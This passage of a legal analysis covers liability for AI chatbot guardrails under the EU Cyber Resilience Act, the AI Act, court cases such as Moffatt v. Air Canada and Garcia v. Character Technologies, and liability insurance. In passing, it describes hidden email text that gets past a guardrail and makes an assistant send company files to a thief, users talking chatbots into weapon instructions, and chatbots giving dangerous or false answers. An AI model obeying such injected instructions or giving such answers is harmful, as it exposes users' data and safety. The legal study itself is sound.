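Suppose an individual publishes a free scanner that sends hostile prompts to chatbots, and accepts donations. She is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers* tells maintainers like her that "you don't have to do anything at all because of the CRA". Her position would change if she charged for an edition or gave security fixes only to donors, but not if companies built the scanner into their products. If she transferred the project to a company of her own, that company could become its steward.

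A non-profit foundation that hosts a guardrail project, employs a developer and manages the releases is the project's steward if businesses build the guardrail into what they sell. It may have no duties for an old research tool that it only hosts, because an organisation is a steward only of the software it sustains.

Under the guidance, a company that sells one edition of a guardrail and gives another away is the manufacturer of the paid edition and the steward of the free one. But it would also be the manufacturer of the free edition if users had to supply an email address for its sales team, or if they could buy extra checks through the free software. The European Commission gives the similar example of a free VPN, a program for private internet connections, that lets users pay for more servers. A company whose free edition leads users to a paid online service therefore can't assume it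 is only a steward. The small company in the retailer's case has no paid edition and receives no payment, so it is probably a steward if it maintains the guardrail for businesses to use, and otherwise has no duties.

A guardrail that customers reach only over the internet is normally a service and outside the act, because the software never runs on their systems. But if the company also supplies a program for customers to install, and that program can't do its job without the online guardrail, the act treats the guardrail as "remote data processing" and part of the product. A separate EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, covers the security of medium-sized and large cloud providers.

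If the integrator runs the retailer's chatbot on its own servers and customers use it in a browser, the act probably doesn't cover it. If the integrator writes the software and delivers it for the retailer to install, the integrator is the manufacturer, even if the retailer is its only customer. Fermigier reports that the Commission takes this view of custom software in its FAQ, while the ORC Working Group regards installing or configuring existing software for a client as a service.

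### Reporting since 11 September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event: an attacker's use of a vulnerability in their product, and a severe incident that affects the product's security. The duty extends to products that were already on the market. Reports go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national incident response team. Fermigier describes three steps:

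- The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours.
- It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours, with technical details and the measures it has taken.
- It sends a final report. For an exploited vulnerability, this is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour notification.

The first two periods run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. According to Orrick, the guidance gives "becoming aware" the same meaning as in EU data protection guidelines, where it requires a reasonable degree of certainty. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of a paid guardrail and the company confirms this at 9 a.m. Monday, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. Thursday. The company must report even if its own code had no flaw, because malicious code running in the product or on users'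 systems can be a severe incident.

A flaw in a component has to be reported only if the product contains the flawed code and can run it. The reporting platform opened with no way to file reports automatically, so staff have to type the details into about twenty fields and can't attach files.

Stewards' reporting duties should probably begin later, on 11 December 2027, because they come from Article 24, which isn't among the provisions that took effect early. If an attack like the one on guardrails-ai hit a free package in December 2026, reporting would apparently be voluntary for a maintainer who was only the package's steward.

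### Duties from 11 December 2027

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must assess its product's cybersecurity risks and design the product to address them. It must release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep technical documentation and a list of software components, and tell users how long it will provide security support. Support has to last five years or more, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The manufacturer must also check that the product meets the act's requirements, which it can do itself for most products, and put the CE marking on it.

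By mid-September 2026, the EU had published none of the technical standards that would help manufacturers show compliance. About 41 are planned, and the two central ones were then expected by 31 October, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu.

A guardrail that a company placed on the market before 11 December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless the company later modifies it substantially. A security fix normally doesn't count as a substantial modification. Adding a new function might, such as letting a tool that only flagged messages run commands on other systems. Under the final guidance, the new duties apply only to the modified part. Companies may release test versions that don't fully comply, but only for as long as the testing takes, so a vendor can't avoid the act by calling its guardrail a beta for years.

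A steward's duties under Article 24 are lighter. It must write and apply a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. Its reporting duties depend on the help it gives. In the draft, the European Commission distinguishes three levels:

- A steward that only manages a project's brand, events or donations has no duty to report. If it learns that attackers are using a flaw, it should tell the maintainers.
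- A steward that provides technical infrastructure, such as code repositories or signing keys, must report severe incidents.
- A steward that provides engineers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are using.

A steward may not put the CE sign on the software, since it hasn't gone through a manufacturer's checks.

### What an integrator must check

An integrator that is the manufacturer of a chatbot must itself check the security of any free guardrail it uses. Article 13(5) requires due diligence, meaning reasonable checks that the component won't compromise the security of the finished product. Recital 34 suggests checking for a CE marking, the history of security updates and known vulnerabilities in public databases, or running extra security tests. A volunteer's guardrail won't have a CE marking, so the other three matter more. The integrator must do more when the risk is greater,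 so a guardrail with access to customers' passwords needs much closer checks than one that processes only anonymous text.

These checks have limits. No database listed the malicious guardrails-ai release in its first minutes, and a long record of regular updates would have made the package look safer. Pinning a version and waiting before installing a new one would have protected the integrator better.

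If the integrator finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the maintainer, deal with the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. The integrator doesn't become responsible for the component's own compliance with the act, but it must handle vulnerabilities in the whole chatbot, including the guardrail, throughout the support period. If the volunteers have stopped maintaining the guardrail, the integrator must repair it, replace it or remove the risk another way.

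Article 25 could make these checks easier. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations, which would confirm that an open-source project meets some or all of the act's requirements. A project's developers, a public authority or a company that uses the software could apply for one, so a volunteer wouldn't necessarily have to pay. No such scheme existed in mid-September 2026. Open-source organisations support the idea in the Eclipse Foundation's *ORC's Joint Statement*, where they note that the details weren't yet available. An attestation would concern security, so the integrator wouldn't necessarily learn from it how many dangerous answers a guardrail misses.

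### Fines and exemptions

Article 64 allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security requirements or a manufacturer's central duties. Lower maximums apply to other breaches. Authorities must take a company's size into account and can also order the company to correct, withdraw or recall a product.

Stewards are exempt from fines for any breach, and under recital 120 member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. An authority can still order a steward to correct its conduct. The exemption covers only actual stewards, so a guardrail company that has misjudged the status of its free edition could be fined as a manufacturer.

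Small enterprises and microenterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, but they must still send the warning. The exemption doesn't cover the 72-hour notification.

### Whether a missed prompt is a vulnerability

If a guardrail's failure to catch a harmful prompt is a vulnerability, the guardrail's manufacturer must deal with it during the support period and report it once an attacker has exploited it. Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. The weakness that lets the prompt through might therefore qualify, but the prompt itself does not.

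The act borrows its definition of a cyber threat from a 2019 EU regulation. The definition covers any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. Recital 51 gives "adversarial attacks" as an example of AI-specific vulnerabilities and mentions outsiders' attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour. The recital concerns high-risk AI systems, but the same attack on an ordinary chatbot is about as much of a security problem.

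However, the act deals only with cybersecurity, and recital 50 leaves other safety risks to other laws. Its definition of a security incident concerns a product's ability to protect data and functions, not the quality of its advice. Treating everything a guardrail misses as a vulnerability would also make guardrails nearly impossible to sell, because manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and every guardrail maker knows that some attacks will get through.

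The missed answer about bleach and acid injured the retailer's customer, but it probably isn't a vulnerability, because he asked an innocent question and nobody attacked anything. By contrast, suppose hidden text in an email gets past a guardrail and makes an AI assistant send a company's files to a thief. The weakness that allowed this looks like an ordinary security flaw, because the attack defeats the protection of confidential data.

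The case of a user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is harder to classify. The user has altered the system's behaviour but hasn't stolen data or damaged anything in the system. The manufacturer could call this a failure of content moderation. An authority could answer that the guardrail exists to block such requests and that the user has defeated it.

A workable test would be whether a specific, repeatable method gives an attacker control over data or functions. A string of characters that reliably switches a guardrail off would meet this test, but a general miss rate of 5% would not. This fits Article 3(41), which defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". It would also spare manufacturers from filing a report whenever one hostile message gets through.

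The duty to report also requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability in someone's system without the owner's permission. A researcher who breaks a guardrail on her own computer doesn't trigger it. A manufacturer usually wouldn't know about an attack on a copy that a customer runs privately unless the customer told them.

No court or authority appears to have decided whether a bypassed guardrail has a vulnerability in this sense, and they have had little opportunity to do so because only the reporting duties apply so far. According to Orrick, the Commission has indicated it may issue further guidance on how the act interacts with the EU's AI Act.

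### Whether a guardrail is a firewall

Some products face stricter checks because an attack on them could do unusual damage. Firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions are in class II of the act's "important" products, and manufacturers normally need an outside body to assess these products. A guardrail resembles a firewall because it filters what passes between a system and the outside world.

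The classification depends on a product's core functionality, the main features it needs for its intended purpose. A guardrail that checks for insults or dangerous household advice judges the content of messages, which is not a firewall's purpose. A guardrail that mainly stops prompt injections from reaching company data is closer to a firewall, because it keeps attackers from gaining access. Under the guidance, a product that does both is still assumed to have a single core functionality, which the manufacturer identifies in its technical documentation, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

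The manufacturer can't just choose the most convenient answer, because promotional materials also help determine what a product is for. A vendor that advertises an "AI firewall" makes it easier for an authority to treat the product as a firewall, but the authority would still have to compare it with the technical description of firewalls in Implementing Regulation 2025/2392. A tool that interprets language may not fit a category written for products that control network traffic. No authority appears to have ruled on how to classify AI guardrails.

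Classification is less of a concern for an integrator because, under Recital 45, a product doesn't become a firewall merely by containing one. A chatbot with a built-in guardrail can therefore stay in the ordinary category. But if the integrator also sells the guardrail separately, it must classify the guardrail as a product of its own.

Even for class II tools, Article 32(5) lets open-source manufacturers use the ordinary procedure, including self-assessment, if they make the technical documentation public. Stewards and volunteers don't have to classify their tools. Classification therefore matters most for a company that sells a closed-source guardrail.

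Evaluation tools are less like firewalls because they test a system without intercepting its messages. But a scanner that searches model files for malicious code could belong to class I, which includes software that searches for malware.

### A breach as evidence in a civil claim

An injured person may be able to use a breach of the act in a claim under other law. Article 7 of the Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective. A breach can also trigger the directive's presumption of a defect if the broken rule is meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a company knowingly sells a guardrail with an open security hole, and an attacker uses the hole to delete a customer's family photographs, the breach is closely connected to the loss. A missing CE marking would be much weaker evidence,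 because adding the marking wouldn't have closed the hole.

A breach of the Act would probably make no difference to the case of the customer who inhaled chlorine. Better protection against attackers wouldn't have changed the chatbot's answer, unless an attacker had tampered with it to make it give dangerous advice. Compliance doesn't prove that a guardrail works well either, since it can be secure against attackers and still be bad at recognising dangerous answers.

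In a negligence claim, the act can help show what a careful company would have done. An integrator that never looked at a guardrail's update history would struggle to defend its conduct as reasonable, because Article 13(5) requires due diligence. In Germany, breaking a law meant to protect particular people can itself lead to liability under section 823(2) of the Civil Code, even for purely financial loss. A business that spent heavily on replacing stolen passwords could use this rule, but it would have to persuade a court that the act protects businesses like it from that kind of loss, a question no court appears to have decided.

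The records the act requires may be as useful to claimants as the breach itself. A manufacturer must keep its technical documentation, including the risk assessment, for at least ten years, and a court can order it to disclose relevant parts. The reports to ENISA can show when the company learned of an attack. Under Article 17(4), merely filing a report doesn't increase a company's liability, but the company can still be liable for the carelessness that made the report necessary. A late report matters to a claimant only if an earlier one would have prevented some of the harm, for instance because users would have received a warning before the attacker reached their machines.

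A claimant could similarly use a steward's cybersecurity policy against it, because a promise in the policy to review every release is written evidence that the steward undertook to do so. A volunteer with no duties under the act can't breach it, so the claimant would have to find another standard of care.

From 11 December 2027, consumer organisations will also be able to bring representative actions against companies whose breaches harm, or could harm, consumers as a group. They can ask a court to stop the breach and seek compensation where other EU or national law provides for it. Recital 124 refers to breaches by "economic operators", a term that covers manufacturers, importers and distributors but doesn't mention stewards, so such an action against a foundation may fail.

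## What the organisation using the tool remains responsible for

The Cyber Resilience Act divides security duties among a tool's suppliers, but an injured customer will usually turn first to the deployer, which in the invented case is the retailer. The retailer sold him the drain cleaner, gave him the advice, and let a chatbot answer questions about chemicals when it could have sent them all to staff. He also knows the retailer's name, but may need a court order to find out which guardrail it used.

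The retailer's part was to decide what the chatbot could talk about, and to choose and supervise the integrator. The integrator chose the guardrail and kept the default threshold. The retailer may not even have known there was a guardrail.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and the ruling from Hamm

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

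The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another.

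The Air Canada ruling was a small-claims decision, made on written submissions, and it doesn't bind other courts. According to National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from small claims court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care, but didn't have to decide whether a tested chatbot with a good guardrail would have been enough.

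The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A chatbot used by Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had wrongly described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic surgery. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such claim. The court held that the chatbot's answers were still the company's own conduct because the company had enough control over the chatbot.

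The court treated changes Aesthetify made after the complaint as evidence of control. The company had the chatbot changed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and it added a filter that removed the word from answers. The US rule limiting evidence of later safety improvements wouldn't necessarily exclude these changes, because it allows such evidence to prove control if the defendant disputes it.

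DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell people. The two decisions don't go that far. The Canadian tribunal found a lack of care, and the German court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and pay €260 in costs. German unfair competition law doesn't require fault for such an order. It also makes companies responsible for what their contractors do, which negligence law doesn't always do. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the German judgment wasn't final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

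The retailer could therefore still argue that it carefully hired a competent specialist and left the technical work to them. The argument would be stronger if the retailer had told the integrator that it sold drain cleaner and had asked to see test results, and much weaker if it had simply bought the cheapest chatbot and switched it on.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives users of AI systems their own duties. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, any organisation that uses an AI system under its authority is a deployer. An organisation is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own brand can therefore be both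 a deployer and a provider.

Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of such a system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign competent people to oversee the system, with the authority and support they need;
- monitor how it works, and suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it seems to present a serious risk;
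- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

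The retailer's chatbot probably isn't high-risk, so these duties wouldn't apply to it. It must still comply with the act's transparency rules, which require that people be able to know they are dealing with an AI. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, those rules took effect on 2 August 2026. If the retailer started using the chatbot to sort job applications, the chatbot would probably become a high-risk system and the retailer its provider.

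The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the original provider to help in that situation by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, and many providers will presumably do so.

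Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of its parts to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. The maintainer of a free guardrail therefore doesn't have to sign an agreement with a company that builds the guardrail into a recruitment system. Recital 89 only encourages open-source developers to publish documentation such as model cards. But the company's own duties stay the same, so it has to find out for itself what the guardrail misses.

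It is less clear whether the exception covers guardrails that are themselves models. A small model that only labels messages safe or unsafe is probably a component. The list doesn't mention models, but the exception excludes general-purpose models, which would be unnecessary if no model could be a component. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can apply almost any written policy, so it is easier to argue that it is a general-purpose model and therefore outside the exception. A paid edition under a commercial licence is outside the exception.

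A guardrail could itself be a high-risk system. Under the amended act, a part whose purpose is to prevent risks to health or safety is a "safety component", and the high-risk list includes safety components used in running the water supply. A guardrail that stops an AI assistant from sending dangerous commands to a waterworks could fit that description. The act's general exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) warns researchers that making something available free of charge doesn't by itself keep its author from being a provider.

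The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, but a court could use Article 26 as a rough guide to what a careful deployer does, even for a system that isn't high-risk.

### Whether using a free guardrail is careful or careless

A company that installed a well-known free guardrail can argue that it took reasonable care, because the law requires only reasonable precautions. If other careful companies use the same guardrail and it does well in published tests, choosing it was a reasonable precaution.

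A Chinese case partly supports this argument. A chatbot gave a user wrong information, insisted it was right, and promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was not. The user sued the company that had developed and ran it. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025 (according to CTILS) or January 2026 (according to Gowling WLG). It found that the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong. But this was a general-purpose chatbot, and a shop can test its chatbot on its own products far more easily than a developer can test one on every possible subject.

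Following common practice isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. A US appeals court held the tugboats' owner responsible even though most tugboat companies didn't supply radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Good published results also prove little if the tests left out household chemicals.

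The customer could argue the opposite from the licence, in which the maintainer refused to promise that the guardrail works and left users to judge that for themselves. He could say that a careful business wouldn't trust his safety to a product that its own maker won't guarantee.

Nearly all open-source software comes without a warranty, including software that banks and hospitals depend on, so the lack of one doesn't show that an organisation chose its guardrail badly. A disclaimer determines who pays for a failure, but it is little guide to how often failures happen. Free guardrails vary enormously in quality, as the tests by Waibl and colleagues showed. The licence still matters because it included a warning to check the guardrail, so a user who checked nothing can't easily claim to have been misled.

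Neither argument gets far without evidence of what the organisation did with the guardrail. The same precaution can help either side:

| Precaution | Helps the organisation if | Helps the claimant if |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Records show that the guardrail caught questions about the shop's own products | Nobody tested it, or a test revealed the problem and the shop launched anyway |
| Version pinning | The shop ran only versions it had tested | It kept an old version after the maintainer had fixed the flaw |
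| Monitoring | Staff read samples of answers and followed up complaints | Logs contain earlier dangerous answers that nobody acted on |
| Second safeguard | It catches what the guardrail tends to miss | It makes the same mistakes, or somebody had switched it off |
| Human fallback | Risky questions go to trained staff whatever the guardrail decides | Customers reach staff only after the guardrail flags a message |

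Local testing is probably the most persuasive of these in the retailer's case, because it takes so little work. Suppose the guardrail misses 30% of dangerous answers about cleaning products. A test with 20 such answers would reveal at least one miss about 99.9% of the time. If the guardrail misses 5%, the same test would reveal a miss about 64% of the time, so a clean result would be weaker evidence that the guardrail is safe, but still some evidence that the retailer took care.

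A second guardrail adds less protection than it may seem to. If two guardrails each miss 10% of dangerous answers and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get past both. But Karne found that safety monitors often miss the same requests, and in the worst case the second guardrail adds nothing. A plain rule that withholds any answer naming two cleaning products would probably miss different messages than a model would.

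The same rule could send those questions to staff. If 2,000 of a million messages name two cleaning products and each takes three minutes to handle, the work takes 100 hours. A large shop would struggle to argue that this is too much work to prevent lung injuries. The retailer's chatbot had a human fallback, but customers reached it only when the guardrail flagged something, so when the guardrail failed, they never reached staff.

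A missing precaution counts only if it would have prevented the injury. Nobody tampered with the retailer's guardrail, so pinning its version would not have helped. Pinning would have protected the companies that installed the malicious LiteLLM release, but a test on cleaning products would not have.

The organisation must also be able to prove what it did. Deployers often lack evidence of how they use, monitor and log their systems because they assume this is the vendor's job, according to an IAPP article on preparing for the AI Act. A dated two-page test report would be stronger evidence in court than a manager's memory of trying the chatbot before launch.

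### Contracts with customers and suppliers

A retailer can try to shift some of the loss to customers through its terms of sale. These terms work better for financial losses than for injuries. UK law, for example, doesn't let a business exclude liability for negligently injuring someone. The retailer also has to show what the terms were and that they covered the claim, which Air Canada failed to do.

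A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes offers a different kind of protection, because it may make relying on an answer less reasonable. Such a notice helped in Hangzhou, but Aesthetify lost on every point despite arguing that the public knows AI answers are unreliable. A general notice would probably not help the retailer much either if the chatbot had just told the customer to go ahead. He asked because he didn't know whether the mixture was safe, and the shop's chatbot was a sensible place to ask. A specific warning beside the chat window, such as "Do not mix this product with bleach", would have been far more useful.

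Contracts with suppliers matter more. Companies with paid licences often get better protection than users of free AI tools, but Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?* notes that AI companies' most common indemnity covers copyright claims. The retailer would need the integrator to indemnify it for injuries caused by the chatbot's answers. The contract should also specify who sets the threshold, who tests new versions and how long the integrator keeps the logs.

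According to IAPP, a US vendor is less likely to be liable if the customer substantially modified the software or if the customer's own specifications caused the defect. If the retailer orders the integrator to loosen the guardrail because it raises too many false alarms, the retailer may therefore have to bear the cost of the extra misses, especially if the integrator objected in writing.

### AI exclusions and AI insurance

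US businesses commonly buy a commercial general liability policy, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. Many of these policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an injury caused by a chatbot as they would a fall on a wet floor. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

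- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for a business's products and completed work.

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system or model that can create content or responses. If the retailer's policy contained CG 40 47, the insurer could refuse to pay for the damage to the customer's lungs because the dangerous advice came from such a system, even if the retailer had a good guardrail. With CG 40 48 alone, the policy should still cover the damage.

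Exclusions in other policies can be broader. Insurance Journal describes an exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for policies covering professional mistakes and directors' liability. It applies even to a failure to recognise AI content made by somebody else. Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* quotes a clause from an actual policy that removes cover for claims "in any way involving" the insured's alleged use of generative AI, and advises businesses to negotiate. A retailer might ask its insurer to limit such a clause to chatbots that run without agreed safeguards.

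It is hard to tell how many policies now contain these clauses. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a review of state filings up to 31 July found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force. A filing lets an insurer use a clause but doesn't show how many customers have it. A retailer can reliably find out whether its own policy has one only by reading the policy, including the attachments that arrive at renewal.

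Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla (2025) introduced a liability policy in April 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, and says it raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a press report on the company's site, explains that a single mistake wasn't originally enough for a payout. The AI had to perform below initial expectations, for example by dropping to 85% correct information from a higher level. On those terms, the retailer might get nothing, because its guardrail may have missed questions about bleach and acid from the first day. A test before launch would help here too, by recording the performance the insurer and the retailer expected.

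The same report quotes a broker's example of a general policy that covers $5 million in losses but only $25,000 of AI-related liability. Technology policies that cover faulty software often exclude bodily injury. A business with a general policy that excludes AI and a technology policy that excludes bodily injury could therefore have no cover if its chatbot injures a customer.

Guardrail failures can also fall between cyber insurance, which covers attacks, and liability insurance. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) describes a product that combines cyber, technology and AI cover, with rules set in advance for dividing a loss among them. This could help a company whose guardrail failed because an attacker had tampered with it, since two separate insurers might each say the other should pay.

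### Who pays in the retailer's case

If the customer sues the retailer in the United States for negligent advice and the court awards him $60,000, the retailer has to pay him even if it can't recover any of the money from anyone else.

If the retailer's general policy has no AI exclusion, its insurer will probably pay, apart from any deductible. The insurer can then take over the retailer's claim against the integrator. If the policy contains the CG 40 47 exclusion, the retailer will probably have to pay the $60,000 and pursue the integrator itself.

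The retailer's claim depends on what the integrator promised. Suppose the contract described the chatbot as suitable for a shop selling household chemicals, but capped the integrator's liability at one year's fees of $24,000. The retailer can recover $24,000 and must bear the remaining $36,000 itself. It may recover nothing if it ordered a looser threshold against the integrator's advice.

The integrator must then pay the $24,000 itself or claim it from its own insurer. Armilla advises companies to ask whether their technology insurance policy excludes liability they have taken on by contract, because such an exclusion can leave a promised indemnity uninsured. The integrator can also try to recover the money from the company that supplied the language model, but its contract with that company probably has its own cap and disclaimers. The guardrail's licence almost certainly prevents the integrator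 from recovering anything from the maintainer or the volunteer.

In Germany, if the chatbot went live in 2027, the customer could instead sue the integrator as the chatbot's manufacturer without having to prove carelessness. The contractual cap wouldn't limit his claim, so the integrator would owe him the full amount. The integrator might then recover part of that amount from the retailer if the retailer was also at fault, for example because it had ignored earlier complaints about dangerous answers.

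If the integrator is insolvent and uninsured, the customer still has his negligence claim against the retailer, but the retailer has nobody worth suing. If the retailer can't pay either, the customer could sue the company behind the language model, but he would have to prove that the model was defective or that the company was careless. If he can't, he bears the loss unless he can persuade a court that the maintainer of a free guardrail owed him a duty of care.

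## How United States courts and bills would assign liability

In the United States, the injured customer could try to avoid the argument over a duty of care by suing the guardrail's maintainer under strict product liability. He would first have to persuade a court that a free guardrail is a product. No federal statute covers that question, so it depends on state law, which courts developed mostly for physical goods.

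### Why courts hesitated to call software a product

Strict product liability grew out of mass production. Buyers no longer dealt with the manufacturer, so they often had no contract with it, and they couldn't easily find out what had gone wrong in the factory. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an article on California law, traces the doctrine to Justice Roger Traynor, who argued that manufacturers are best placed to prevent injuries from defective goods and to insure against them as a cost of doing business. The doctrine did not extend to services because a provider normally deals with each customer directly.

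Software didn't fit either category well because it is intangible and often comes with a continuing service. Much of it also conveys ideas, which courts don't treat as products. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. A federal court rejected her product liability claim because the harm came from the game's expressive content.

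Courts have been more open to treating software as a product when it works as a tool. The appeals court that refused to hold the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia liable contrasted the book with pilots' technical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also count as a product.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as tangible property "distributed commercially", and includes other things, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are similar enough. A guardrail is fairly similar to electricity in this respect, because every user gets the same code and uses it for the same job. The word "commercially" is a bigger obstacle to a claim against a volunteer. Free distribution can be commercial under the Restatement if it promotes a business, so a company that gives away a basic guardrail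 to sell a better one is more exposed to liability than a volunteer.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to its characters, died by suicide in February 2024. The company argued that its app was a service and that product liability law didn't cover words and ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims, including those for product liability, to proceed.

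Judge Anne Conway separated the app's design from the content of its conversations. Garcia had complained about content, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She had also complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like people. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She therefore treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it.

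This distinction between content and design helps the retailer's customer if he claims that the chatbot had no working safeguard for questions about mixing chemicals, rather than that it gave him wrong advice. The missing safeguard is a complaint about design, and quite close to Garcia's complaint that users couldn't exclude indecent content. But a lawyer can describe almost any harmful answer as a missing filter, which weakens the distinction.

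The court also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. That reasoning is weaker against the guardrail's maintainer, who neither created the risk nor controls the chatbot.

Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she didn't decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. No higher court reviewed her order. She refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). Other courts can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

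### Disagreement since *Garcia*

California's courts are divided over similar claims about social media. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a judge dismissed the product liability claims, reasoning that social media platforms are services. The negligence claims survived, and in March 2026 a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users. In *Neville v. Snap*, another judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let product liability claims over Snapchat proceed. As SCOCAblog notes, courts applying California law have also disagreed about whether Uber's app is a product.

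A February 2025 ruling in *Bogard v. TikTok* is closer to the guardrail case. Parents had sued YouTube and TikTok, and a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed their product claims. According to the law firm Dechert, she found that the parents hadn't clearly identified a defective product, and that the companies' content moderation processes weren't subject to product liability law. A guardrail also moderates content, so its maintainer would certainly cite this case. The customer could answer that a downloaded guardrail is a finished piece of software that runs without its maker, whereas handling complaints is an activity the platform carries out. That answer would be weaker for a guardrail that runs as an online service.

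The next rulings may concern ChatGPT and Google's chatbot. In February 2026, a California judge grouped a series of lawsuits as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (Murphy, 2026, *Order Re*), but the name doesn't mean that he considers ChatGPT a product. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI that includes a strict liability claim. That decision was about overlap with a similar case in state court (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

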